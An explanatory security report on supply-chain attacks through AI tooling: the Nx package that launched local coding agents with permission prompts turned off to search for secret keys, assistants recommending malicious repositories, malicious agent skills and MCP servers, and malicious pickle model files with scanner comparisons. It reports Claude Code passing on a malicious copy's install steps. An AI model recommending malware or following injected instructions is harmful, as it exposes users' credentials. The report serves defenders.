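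The second attack used AI tools already on the victim's computer. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used program for building large JavaScript projects. They had exploited a flaw in the project's automated GitHub workflows to steal the token that authorises new releases on npm. When someone installed the package on a Mac or Linux computer, a script in it ran immediately. The script collected credentials, then looked for the command-line AI tools Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts switched off and asked it to list files likely to contain wallets or secret keys.

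An ordinary script could have done a similar search, but the AI tools saved the attackers from writing precise search rules. The case also shows a limit of permission prompts. They protect users from their own agent's mistakes, but another program running under the same account can start the agent without the prompts.

The malware uploaded what it found to a new public repository in each victim's own GitHub account. npm removed the malicious versions within hours, but anyone could read the stolen credentials until GitHub later took down the repositories. Because the repositories were public, researchers could also count them, and they found more than a thousand.

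### Agents that recommend malware

An agent can also lead its user to malware while searching for a tool. The security firm Island found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in a campaign it calls FakeGit, which peaked in April 2026. More than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers. Their payload installed a program that steals credentials and active login sessions, so changing a password is not enough to shut the attacker out.

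Island then asked three AI products to find new tools, as Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) reports. Gemini and ChatGPT each recommended a malicious repository as the first choice for a free Walmart MCP server. Claude Code, looking for a skill that writes film-style prompts, recommended a legitimate one but also passed on a malicious copy's installation steps, which included clicking past a Windows security warning. In other runs, Claude Code examined the malicious copy more closely and refused to recommend it.

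Island chose the searches and does not report how many it tried, so the results show that assistants can do this but not how often. Claude Code's differing answers suggest that one refusal is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

More than 600 listings for the FakeGit repositories also appeared in public directories of AI tools, some of which automatically copy a project's description, including its download link. An agent or person who found the same tool in several places might think it was genuine, even though all the listings came from one source.

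On 23 April 2026 Field Effect, which monitors other companies' computers for intrusions, detected the malware Atomic Stealer starting from a Claude Code session in the code editor Cursor on a customer's machine. The firm believes that someone tricked the operator into having the agent download and run the malicious commands. This is direct evidence that malware ran through an agent, which none of the registry counts can provide, though it concerns one incident.

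### What the numbers count

The figures attached to these campaigns measure different things, and most are several steps removed from a victim.

| Campaign | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | 1,500 a week | Downloads of the package from npm |
| ClawHub skills | Nearly 7,000 | Downloads of skills from the most active malicious account |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | More than 1.7 million | Installations added up across the whole family of skills |
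| FakeGit | More than 14 million | File downloads from about 200 of the repositories |
| TrojanPony | 487 | Public repositories that held the malicious files |
| Nx | More than 1,000 | Repositories of stolen data in victims' accounts |

Only the Nx figure counts something the malware did after it ran. A download may come from a researcher, an automated system or someone who never opened the file. Someone who installed all the cloned Paperclip skills could be counted several times, and some installations date from before the attacker altered the files. The attack also depended largely on an agent reading the set-up guide, so a user who already had Paperclip running might never have triggered it. Zenity says it does not know the number of unique victims.

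Attackers may also inflate download counts to make malware look popular. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals abused GitHub, YouTube and VirusTotal to push crypto-stealing malware* (2026) describes a campaign with more than 44,000 recorded downloads from one site. About 37,460 appeared to come from Android devices, although the software ran only on Windows and macOS. Researchers at the security firm Check Point suggest that the attackers used a bank of Android devices to raise the count.

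Undetected attacks push the error in the opposite direction. Researchers noticed the ClawHub campaign partly because the attackers published hundreds of nearly identical skills that used the same servers. A single carefully written skill aimed at one insurer would be much harder to find. TrojanPony ran for about four months before AIR described it, and by then nobody had submitted its malicious files to VirusTotal.

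The cases also come mostly from places that outsiders can search. Anyone can download every skill on ClawHub, as Koi did, but outsiders can't search the files that the insurer's customers upload. A company that finds malware in such files has little reason to publish its findings. So the lack of a recorded attack through an uploaded invoice is poor evidence that such attacks are rare.

Commercial interest affects the reports too. Koi ends its ClawHub report by offering a free scanner and inviting readers to discuss its paid product, and it ends its postmark-mcp report by describing the service it sells. Snyk reported malicious skills on ClawHub, and its own scanner later passed a TrojanPony copy. This does not make the technical findings unreliable. Koi and VirusTotal published identical fingerprints for the Windows program and the main Mac program behind the ClawHub skills, so other researchers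 can confirm that they examined the same files. Claims that a threat is unprecedented, or about which products would have caught it, deserve more caution. Koi, for example, claims that no traditional security tool would have flagged postmark-mcp but reports no test of any.

A case report cannot give a scanner's error rate. The three passes on skills.sh were all for one malicious skill, and there is no count of the malicious skills that the same scanners caught. Attacks that a control stopped early rarely become case reports, because there is little to investigate.

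## How common malicious components are

The insurer can't use campaign reports to judge how risky it is to download a skill for reading repair estimates, because the reports usually give the number of malicious skills found but not the number searched. Help Net Security, for example, reports more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills but gives no total.

Three surveys of whole registries from early 2026 reported very different rates of malicious skills. Koi found 341 among 2,857 skills, or 12%. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk, 2026) confirmed 76 among 3,984, or 1.9%. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 157 among 98,380, or 0.16%.

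The highest rate is about 75 times the lowest. If the insurer installed 20 random skills, its chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be 92% at a malicious rate of 12%, 32% at 1.9%, and 3% at 0.16%. Most of the gap comes from where and when the researchers looked, and how much proof they required before calling a skill malicious.

### Insecure, suspicious and malicious

Many published rates count insecure or suspicious skills rather than malicious ones. A skill is insecure if it has a weakness that an attacker could exploit, such as a password written into its instructions. It is suspicious if a scanner has flagged it. It is malicious if somebody built it to do harm. An insecure skill may come from a careless but honest author, and a suspicious one may have nothing wrong with it.

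Snyk's scanner found at least one critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%) and at least one problem of any severity in 1,467 (36.8%). People then confirmed 76 as malicious. Snyk (2026) announced the results under a headline that refers to "1467 Malicious Payloads", but most of those 1,467 skills had weaknesses such as careless handling of passwords, or merely read web pages that an attacker might tamper with. The headline also puts prompt injection at 36%, while a table on the same page gives 2.6% for ClawHub. The page says that 10.9% of ClawHub skills contain hard-coded secrets. The technical report gives 0.7%, which fits its count of 34 such skills.

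Surveys of risky capabilities also measure insecurity. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes a study in which Noma Security checked hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for eight risky capabilities. Most of the widely used skills had at least one. Many tools need such capabilities, such as running code, to do their job, so combinations matter more. Half of the MCP servers that could contact the outside world also took in untrusted material and had access to sensitive data, a combination the insurer's claims assistant shares.

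The highest rates come from the marketplaces' own scanners, which in March 2026 flagged 46.8% of the skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Context Matters* that many of these were false alarms, because a scanner usually examines a skill without the software project it belongs to. For example, a skill that reads login keys looks malicious without the project documentation that explains why it needs them.

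Researchers collected 238,180 skills. They matched the skills that raised high-risk alerts to their surrounding GitHub projects where they could, which gave 2,887 pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the project's documentation and code matched what the skill claimed to do, and scored the project's age, activity and popularity. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That percentage is a share of these flagged cases, not of all the skills collected.

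The method probably also clears some attackers. Whoever cloned Paperclip copied the entire project, so the clone's documentation and code would have matched the skills well. Only its recent creation and lack of popularity would have counted against it, and attackers can buy popularity.

Scanners also differ in what they detect. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared the registry's overall verdicts with those of the scanners behind them. SkillSpector, a scanner built on a language model, flagged 75.3% of the skills that the registry labeled suspicious but only 6.8% of those it labeled malicious. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the malicious group. The registry's verdicts were also automatic, so these percentages measure agreement between programs, not accuracy. *After the Party* (2026) reports that scanners' verdicts change over time. The share of skills that a registry labels suspicious can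 therefore change even if the skills stay the same.

### What each survey counted

| | Koi | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | ClawHub | Every skill ever hosted on ClawHub, plus the 100 most used on skills.sh | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two indexes of skills on GitHub |
| When | Early February 2026 | Up to 3 February 2026 | January 2026 |
| What counted as malicious | Delivering malware, stealing credentials or opening a backdoor | A harmful payload that a reviewer confirmed by reading | Harmful behaviour, with evidence that the author intended it |
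| Whether researchers ran the skills | Koi examined the malware behind them but reported no run of each skill | No runs reported | Yes, the 4,287 that matched a suspicious pattern |

Snyk's count of 76 is a minimum because, by its own account, its team did not have time to review every skill the scanner flagged. Dividing 76 by 3,984 treats all the unreviewed skills as harmless, although many were malicious. The ClawHub account with more than 300 malicious skills probably uploaded most of them within the period Snyk covered. Snyk and Koi therefore examined much the same marketplace within days of each other, and the difference between Snyk's 1.9% and Koi's 12% comes more from how much each team reviewed than from changes in ClawHub.

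Liu and colleagues required the most proof. They first searched all 98,380 skills for 14 patterns from known attacks, such as collecting stored passwords or downloading a script and running it. A language model also read the instructions for signs of manipulation. This left 4,287 suspicious skills, or 4.4%.

They then ran each of these skills in an isolated container with fake login keys, using three to five different requests and a 60-second limit. They saw suspicious behaviour in 762 cases, such as a fake key leaving the container or a connection to an undocumented address. Two researchers separately examined all 762 and counted a skill as malicious only if both thought this at least probable, which left 157. Most of the 605 they rejected were legitimate tools with alarming abilities, such as password managers and network security testers. The registries removed 147 of the 157 within 30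 days of being told about them, which suggests that the confirmed cases were sound.

This strictness means some attacks were missed. The researchers rechecked a random tenth (413) of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed. About eight were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold, which would scale up to roughly 80 more malicious skills and a rate of 0.24%. But 93% of the 413 contained triggers that had not gone off within the 60 seconds, and nobody knows how many of those would have done harm. If all of them would, the rate would be about 4%. The team also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, so the count would miss any attack of an unfamiliar kind.

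### The effect of a single campaign

Koi attributed 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found to one campaign. Excluding that campaign, 6 of 2,522 skills were malicious, or 0.24%. One publisher was also behind 85 of the 157 malicious skills in the study by Liu and colleagues, and excluding that publisher lowers the rate to 0.07%. Each of the 85 skills impersonated a different well-known brand and used the same template, which assured users that their credentials would never leave the machine.

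Excluding the largest campaign from each survey shrinks the gap from about 75-fold to about threefold. Six skills are too few for a precise rate, but those campaigns explain most of the disagreement. Koi surveyed a small, new marketplace just after someone had flooded it with malicious uploads, whereas Liu and colleagues used much larger indexes and finished collecting before most of those uploads.

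The 0.24% and 12% rates can both be accurate, because a registry's rate can change by a factor of ten or more within days and a survey measures it at only one moment. About one in eight skills on ClawHub was malicious that week. By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled, but ClawHub had grown even faster, and the rate had dropped to under 8%.

The number of different skills scanned by the security firm ESET also grew, from 60,000 by March 2026 to almost 900,000 by May, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026).

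| ESET's count | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills scanned | 60,000 | Almost 900,000 |
| Suspicious | About 10,000 (17%) | More than 25,000 (3%) |
| Malicious | About 600 (1%) | More than 3,000 (0.3%) |

The number of malicious skills rose fivefold while their share fell by two-thirds. The share fell mostly because ESET scanned far more skills, so the drop doesn't mean the problem was going away. The article does not explain how ESET distinguished suspicious skills from malicious ones, so the 0.3% can't be compared closely with the 0.16% from January.

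A survey also misses skills that turn malicious later, as the cloned Paperclip skills did. Holzbauer and colleagues found another way this could happen. Some marketplaces only point to skills stored on GitHub, and seven of those GitHub projects had been abandoned in a way that would let a stranger take over their addresses. The seven projects supplied 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations. These skills are insecure today and would become malicious if an attacker claimed their addresses.

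### What the known malicious skills do

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest collection of real attacks, with 703 malicious skills that attackers published on ClawHub. The team started from public reports, looked for other skills by the same accounts, and recovered deleted ones from the change history of the projects that had hosted them. Two researchers confirmed that each of these skills was malicious by reading it, but did not run it.

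Of the 703 skills, 609 (86.6%) were built to deliver malware, and 607 used a fake prerequisite, the trick also used in the ClawHub campaign, to deliver malware or do other harm. Only 33 mainly stole credentials directly, and 18 mainly sent out other data. Fifty accounts published all 703 skills, and two of those accounts published 569 (81%). About a third of the skills targeted cryptocurrency.

Twelve skills (1.7%) attacked the agent's own workings, a kind of attack that has no equivalent in ordinary malicious packages. One changed the agent's settings so that every new session would fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again. Another rewrote the agent's statement of its purpose and told it to spread the new version to other agents.

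The way Guo and colleagues searched must have made their collection more lopsided than the full set of attacks. They started from public reports, which cover attackers who have already been caught, and then followed those attackers' accounts, which favors the prolific ones. The collection is good evidence about the attacks defenders know of, but it can't show what share of skills are malicious, because nobody counted the harmless ones alongside it. A scanner tested only on these 703 skills would mostly be tested on a single trick.

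The study by Guo and colleagues also seems to conflict with the one by Liu and colleagues on where attackers put the harmful part, though much of the difference comes from how the two label attacks. Guo and colleagues class most of their 703 skills as code attacks, while Liu and colleagues found 84% of the harmful features in the written instruction file and under 9% in scripts. A command printed in the instructions for the agent to run counts as code under one scheme and as part of the instruction file under the other. Under either scheme, a scanner that reads only the scripts would miss most of the harmful content.

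### Packages, MCP servers and dependencies

The widest survey so far covers more than skills. Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, drawn from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports the results mostly as shares of the components that Ox flagged:

- Among flagged MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, which means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description. Another measure, code that runs during installation or loading, came to 16%.
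- Among flagged skills, the corresponding figures were 26% and 0%, and 44% told the agent to send data out.

The article doesn't give the number of flagged components, so none of these percentages shows how common malicious components are in a registry. They describe the methods used in the attacks that Ox found. The 0% also needs some caution, because one of the TrojanPony copies ran its malware during installation.

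Ox's figures on MCP servers are more relevant to what the insurer can check. Ox could identify an owner of the source code for only 70% of the servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It found that 67% ran on the publisher's machines, where outsiders cannot examine the code. In the first version Ox observed, 82% were already malicious, so there was no clean version to compare them with, as there was for postmark-mcp.

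VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 skills that others submitted for analysis, which are a poor sample for estimating how common malicious skills are. People tend to submit files that worry them, which raises the malicious share. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, ClawHub has also automatically sent every newly published skill to VirusTotal since February, which lowers the share. The malicious share of this mixture would therefore not describe any particular marketplace. The collection is more useful for studying methods of concealment.

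Fewer such counts exist for model repositories. The security firm Acronis documented malicious payloads disguised as models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, but the published summary includes no total.

All these surveys classify a component by its own contents. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, studied what else a skill depends on. A skill may tell the agent to use other skills, install packages or connect to MCP servers, and each of those may have dependencies of its own. Few skill authors declare these dependencies in machine-readable form, so the researchers built a tool that extracts them from the skill's instructions and scripts. They applied it to 1,434,046 skills listed on skillsmp.com on 6 June 2026.

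In an extreme case, a skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 referred to three other skills and no packages. Following the chain of references led to 1,754 packages. Someone at the insurer who read that skill's folder carefully would have seen none of those packages.

The team then looked for components that Koi, Snyk and others had publicly reported as malicious. They found 194 skills that either matched a reported malicious skill or depended on one, and in 26 of these (13.4%) the connection ran only through other skills. The paper says at one point that about 13.4% of skills inherit such a connection, but that is a share of the 194. The 194 make up about 0.014% of all 1.43 million skills, far below the lowest rate among the three surveys. The count relies on earlier public reports, and registries had already removed many of the reported skills, so it measures what remained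 after the clean-up. One skill still pointed to postmark-mcp months after the theft came to light, and other skills in the same project depended on that one.

Broader searches for warning signs produced much larger numbers. For example, 6,097 skills contained or depended on something that downloads and runs remote code, and in 64% of them only the dependencies did this. These skills are suspicious but not necessarily malicious, since many legitimate installers work the same way. Still, a scanner that reads one folder at a time would miss most of the signs.

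### From a listing to a customer's machine

None of these surveys weights skills by how often people install them. The insurer would be more likely to choose a popular skill than a random one. Snyk's scanner found no critical problems among the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, but found them in 13.4% of skills across ClawHub. A firm that installs only established skills may therefore face a risk well below the registry-wide rates. That practice gives little protection against a malicious skill that becomes popular itself, as one of the cloned Paperclip skills did on the same directory.

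McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples of AI-related malware, of which only 12 appeared on customers' protected machines. About 97% existed only in VirusTotal and on isolated test machines. Most were demonstrations, tests of security products or submissions by researchers.

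The team's sample included any malware that involved AI, such as programs that only used the name of an AI brand, programs whose code a language model had written, and programs that used a model to decide their next step while running. Little of it involved malicious skills or MCP servers, so the insurer cannot take 12 out of 405 as the chance that a malicious skill gets through. The figure also doesn't give the number of victims, because one piece of malware may be on a single computer or on thousands.

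There is reason to distrust totals from public malware collections, because they mix researchers' experiments with criminals' tools. But Palo Alto Networks can count only what its own products detect, and its paying customers are unlikely to include home users who install an agent and add a dozen skills from ClawHub.

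## Tests of model files, loaders and their scanners

A program on the insurer's server loads the damage-estimation model from a file before the claims assistant can assess a photograph of storm damage. If that file is a pickle, loading it can run an attacker's code. The insurer can use a format that holds only numbers instead of pickle, load the pickle with a program that blocks most functions, or scan the file first. Researchers have run restricted loaders and scanners on the same collection of files, so readers can compare what each lets through and what each wrongly blocks.

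### How a pickle file runs code

Besides numbers, a saved model usually contains layers, settings and other Python objects that a program must rebuild. Pickle can save almost any of these objects as a list of instructions for the Pickle Machine, a small interpreter inside Python. The interpreter follows the instructions in order, keeps partly built objects on a stack, and returns the top object when it finishes.

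Most instructions only create plain values, such as a number or a list. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, sort the instructions that matter for security into three kinds: import, invoke and alter. Rebuilding one layer of the damage model could use all three:

1. **Import:** The file gives the name of a function that builds an array, and Python fetches that function from the libraries on the computer.
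2. **Invoke:** The file supplies the stored numbers and their shape, and the Pickle Machine calls the function with them.
3. **Alter:** The Pickle Machine puts the finished array into the layer as its weights.

An attacker uses the same steps with a different function. According to the Python documentation's *pickle* page, the file stores only a function's name and not its code, but Python already includes functions that run operating system commands. A malicious file contains the name of one of these functions and a command as its argument, and the command runs with the permissions of the account that loads the model. The documentation's advice is "Only unpickle data you trust."

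Pickle is still common. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them in March 2025. Qin and colleagues applied a similar popularity threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found pickle models in 929 of 10,023 repositories (9.3%). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the later count leaves out older repositories, including those that people still download, but they suggest that publishers of new models mostly choose other formats.

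### Formats that hold only numbers

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header, according to *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025). The header lists each array's name, shape, number type and position in the file, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes safetensors as a pure data format with no executable logic. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no way to specify a function for the loader to call.

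GGUF, released in 2023, also holds arrays and descriptive information. It is popular for running language models on ordinary computers, and *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025) lists llama.cpp, GPT4All and Ollama among the programs that support it.

The safety of both formats still depends on the program that reads them. For example, a malformed safetensors header can describe overlapping arrays, which may crash a poorly written loader. A worse bug could let a file corrupt the program's memory and run code. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) looked for such bugs in a GGUF parser. The researchers altered valid files in planned ways, then used a fuzzer, a program that generates many variants and builds on those that reach new parts of the parser. Tools that watch for memory errors found none, and no malformed file got past the parser's checks. This is reasonable evidence about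 the parts of the parser that the tests reached, but the researchers note that bugs may remain elsewhere.

The server also needs code that defines the model's layers, which a file of numbers doesn't include. If the insurer downloads that code from the same stranger, it is again running a stranger's program. This risk is smaller when a well-known library already defines the layers.

Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle copy in the repository for older software, and people who adapt a safetensors model sometimes add a pickle file that records their training settings. The insurer should therefore download only the files it needs. If a model exists only as a pickle, someone has to load it once to convert it, and should do so on an isolated machine.

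### Text formats that rebuild objects

A model file that avoids pickle can still run code when it is loaded. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, which saves models made with the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Both describe a model's structure in JSON, a plain-text data format, and both offered a way to load models that their documentation presented as safer. By reading the source code, the researchers found six flaws, each of which let a malicious model file run code as it loaded.

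| Software | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | The loader accepted functions from outside Keras | Version 3.9 imports only from a short list of trusted modules |
| Keras | A file could use Keras's own functions to switch off "safe mode" | Keras accepts only certain kinds of object and blocks several internal functions |
| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on files in an older format, and users got no warning | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to those files |
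| Skops (two flaws) | The safety check and the loader relied on different parts of an object's description | Version 0.12.0 makes the check match what the loader uses |
| Skops | A tool for documenting models could switch to a pickle-based loader without warning | Version 0.13.0 requires the user's permission |

Keras and Skops turned names in the JSON into Python functions and called them, much as the Pickle Machine does, even though JSON itself contains no instructions. A model file's safety therefore depends more on what the loader will build from it than on whether it looks like data. ONNX, another model format, is harder to abuse because it describes a model using a limited set of predefined mathematical operations. However, it can't represent some models and is much less suited to further training.

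The developers have fixed all six flaws, and the study does not report that criminals used any of them. The fixes protect only people who install them, and the researchers found that Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases. Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, adding that "models are code". The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the third flaw themselves.

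Names such as "safe mode" can make people more comfortable loading models. The researchers surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Their average comfort with loading a Keras model was 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about a file running code fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small and recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures may not hold for practitioners in general.

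### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader runs the Pickle Machine but lets a file use only the functions and classes on a permitted list. PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, includes one called the weights-only loader, which has been the default since version 2.6. The loader's list covers little beyond what PyTorch needs to rebuild arrays of numbers, so it also rejects many harmless models.

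Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to refuse fewer models. It analyses the source code of the library a model comes from. Starting with the model's class, it works out which kinds of object such a model contains, which kinds those contain, and so on, then lists the functions needed to rebuild them. Each library therefore gets its own list. PickleBall sets separate permissions for importing something and calling it. For YOLOv11, a family of models that recognise objects in images, it permits 1,816 imports but only 61 calls. If a file imports anything else, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only when something tries to use it.

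The weights-only loader and PickleBall both stopped all 84 malicious pickle models in a test that also included 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. The weights-only loader refused to load 95 of the harmless models (38%), and PickleBall refused 51 (20%).

The refusals were concentrated in a few libraries. The weights-only loader accepted every model from 12 libraries and none from the other four. PickleBall refused 44 of the 63 YOLO models, a kind the insurer might well choose to find damage in photographs. The researchers chose libraries that define their own kinds of model, which are the hardest for a general list to cover. Among 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, a smaller share, 15.4%, contained a model that the weights-only loader would refuse.

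Developers may also turn off a loader's protection if it rejects harmless models. Flair's developers disabled the weights-only loader in the text-processing library's own code because it rejected their models. Anyone who loads a flair model in the usual way therefore doesn't get that protection, perhaps without knowing.

Restricted loaders can also have bugs. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier a malicious file could run commands even with the weights-only setting on. OSV's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a later flaw, fixed in version 2.10.0, that could corrupt memory and potentially run code. The perfect score against 84 malicious models is consistent with these reports because those models relied on calling functions the loader forbids.

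An attacker might also do harm using only permitted functions, as in the second Keras flaw. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or the weights-only loader, but did not rule one out.

### Scanning before loading

A scanner examines the file and leaves the user to decide whether to load it, so it doesn't break harmless models as a restricted loader can. Most scanners for pickle files check the names of imported functions against a list. ModelScan lists dangerous functions, Fickling lists harmless ones, and PickleScan uses both kinds of list. Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files with PickleScan, the antivirus program ClamAV, and scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, and displays the most severe verdict.

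Digregorio and colleagues tested this system with Hugging Face's permission. Several weeks after the six flaws in Keras and Skops became public, the team uploaded a demonstration file for each. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "Unsafe". One never received a final label because a scan stayed in the queue. The other two, both Skops files, were labelled "Safe", although none of the scanners supported that format. "Safe" can therefore mean that no scanner could judge the file. Hugging Face also labelled two harmless Keras files "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can carry code.

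Qin and colleagues found more false alarms. Their survey included 8,859 pickle models with a Hugging Face scan result, of which 2,998 were labelled "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They examined all 21 "unsafe" models and found nothing malicious. They then ran PickleScan on these 21 and on 685 other harmless models for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result. PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of the 706 (25%).

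Many of the false alarms come from judging a function by its name. For example, Python's getattr function fetches an attribute by name. YOLO models use it to rebuild the part that detects objects, but an attacker can use it to reach something dangerous. A scanner that relies on a list of function names has to flag both uses or neither.

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, examines how a file uses each function. It works in three steps:

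1. The model's own framework, such as PyTorch, finds the pickle instructions inside the file. Scanners and loaders sometimes disagree about what a file contains, the mismatch described earlier for other formats, and this step reduces that risk.
2. DITTO works through the instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and records what each would have imported, called or changed. It then discards routine steps, which cuts the average record from 2,995 steps to 404.
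3. A language model reads the shortened record and judges whether the file is rebuilding a model or doing something else.

The record for a YOLO model shows getattr fetching an ordinary part of the detector, so DITTO passes the file. A malicious file's record might show a function running code that the attacker supplied.

The team compared scanners using F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) and recall. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. It is 1 when a scanner makes no mistakes and low if either precision or recall is low. On the PickleBench benchmark, which has 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO flagged all 92 malicious files and about seven harmless ones. This gave it 100% recall, about 93% precision and an average F1 of 0.966 over three runs.

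| Scanner | Files it could scan (of 1,051) | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 |
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 |

The scores count only the files that each scanner managed to scan. This favors ModelScan, which could not scan 218 files, a fifth of the benchmark. Its published rates imply that about nine of those files were malicious. If the insurer loaded them all, ModelScan's F1 would fall to about 0.74. If the insurer refused them all, it would block about 209 more harmless models, and F1 would fall to about 0.40.

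Other features of the benchmark favour DITTO. DITTO's makers also built PickleBench, and 715 of its 1,051 files came from their study of where existing scanners fail. These include the 21 harmless models that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled and nine malicious files that the team made to expose gaps. PickleScan raised far fewer false alarms on files not chosen this way. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) found that it flagged 16 of PickleBall's 252 harmless models, or 6%. ModelScan and Fickling did no better on PickleBall's collection than on PickleBench.

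F1 also depends on how common malicious files are. They make up about 9% of PickleBench. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 that people uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026, or 0.04%. At that rate, a scanner with DITTO's error rates would flag about 39 malicious models and 700 harmless ones in every 100,000, and its F1 would be about 0.1. Reviewers would still have far fewer false alarms to check than with PickleScan, whose 28.7% false positive rate would produce nearly 29,000.

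DITTO's results also depend on its language model. The main tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO flagged only three harmless files but missed 24 malicious ones. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. In seven of the 20 false alarms across the three main runs, the DeepSeek model's explanation described the file as harmless but its verdict was "likely malicious". The record that the language model reads comes from an untrusted file, so it could contain a prompt injection. DITTO still caught the malicious file in the one such attack tested, but a single test is weak evidence of resistance.

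### Known attacks and new ones

Benchmarks of malicious models mostly contain attacks already caught, often with the kind of scanner under test. Ali and Case provide the best check on whether such benchmarks predict how well scanners detect new attacks. They ran four scanners on PickleBall's 84 malicious models, then on the 41 they had newly found on Hugging Face.

| Scanner | Known malicious models flagged (of 84) | New malicious models flagged (of 41) |
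|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 (89%) | 12 (29%) |
| PickleScan | 79 (94%) | 23 (56%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 (98%) | 38 (93%) |
| Fickling | 2 (2%) | 33 (80%) |

On the new files, ModelScan's recall fell by two-thirds and PickleScan's by more than a third. Many of these files called functions that were missing from the scanners' lists, and some came in forms that the scanners could not read. ModelAudit's recall fell much less, but it had also flagged 91 of the 252 harmless models. The scanners' ranking also changed, so results on the known attacks would have been a poor guide to choosing between ModelScan and Fickling.

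Fickling's 2% result should be treated with caution. Ali and Case report that Fickling could not read PyTorch's archive files, but when Qin and colleagues ran it on largely the same malicious models, it missed only 1.2% of those it scanned. The two teams may have used different versions or settings. The difference between their Fickling results was larger than most of the differences between scanners.

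The 41 new models are not a random sample of new attacks either, because Ali and Case found them with their own detonation tool, ModelShield. It loads each model, gives it made-up input where needed, and records the resulting requests to the operating system. It compares these with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a login key and then sending data of a similar size to an outside address. Half of the models took less than about 12 seconds each.

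ModelShield necessarily detected all 41, so that number doesn't measure its recall. The researchers separately ran the other scanners on 10,000 models and examined every file that any of them flagged. Only eight of the 565 flagged models were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five. In two of the cases it missed, the file crashed the loading program before the payload ran. In the third, the model read a sensitive file but did nothing harmful with it during the test. The scanners that read files found these three models, which the trial run missed, but also raised 557 false alarms.

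ModelShield flagged none of PickleBall's 252 harmless models, but it caught only 47 of the 84 malicious ones. The misses reflect the benchmark as much as ModelShield. Sixteen of the supposedly malicious models only printed text, and others wrote a harmless file, contained programming errors or needed Windows. Most such files just demonstrate that loading a model can run code. GPT-4.1-nano's 24 misses within DITTO were of the same kind. Whether to count these as errors depends on what the insurer wants to detect. A file that runs a command to print a greeting does no damage, but a model that estimates roof damage has no reason to run commands, so refusing it would be sensible.

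Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 newly found models as real-world malware. One appeared on 27 March 2026, posing as a language model. Loading it opened a connection that gave the attacker control of the computer. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it in that time. The model it imitated needs about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes. A check that compared the file's size with its description would have raised suspicion without any knowledge of the attack.

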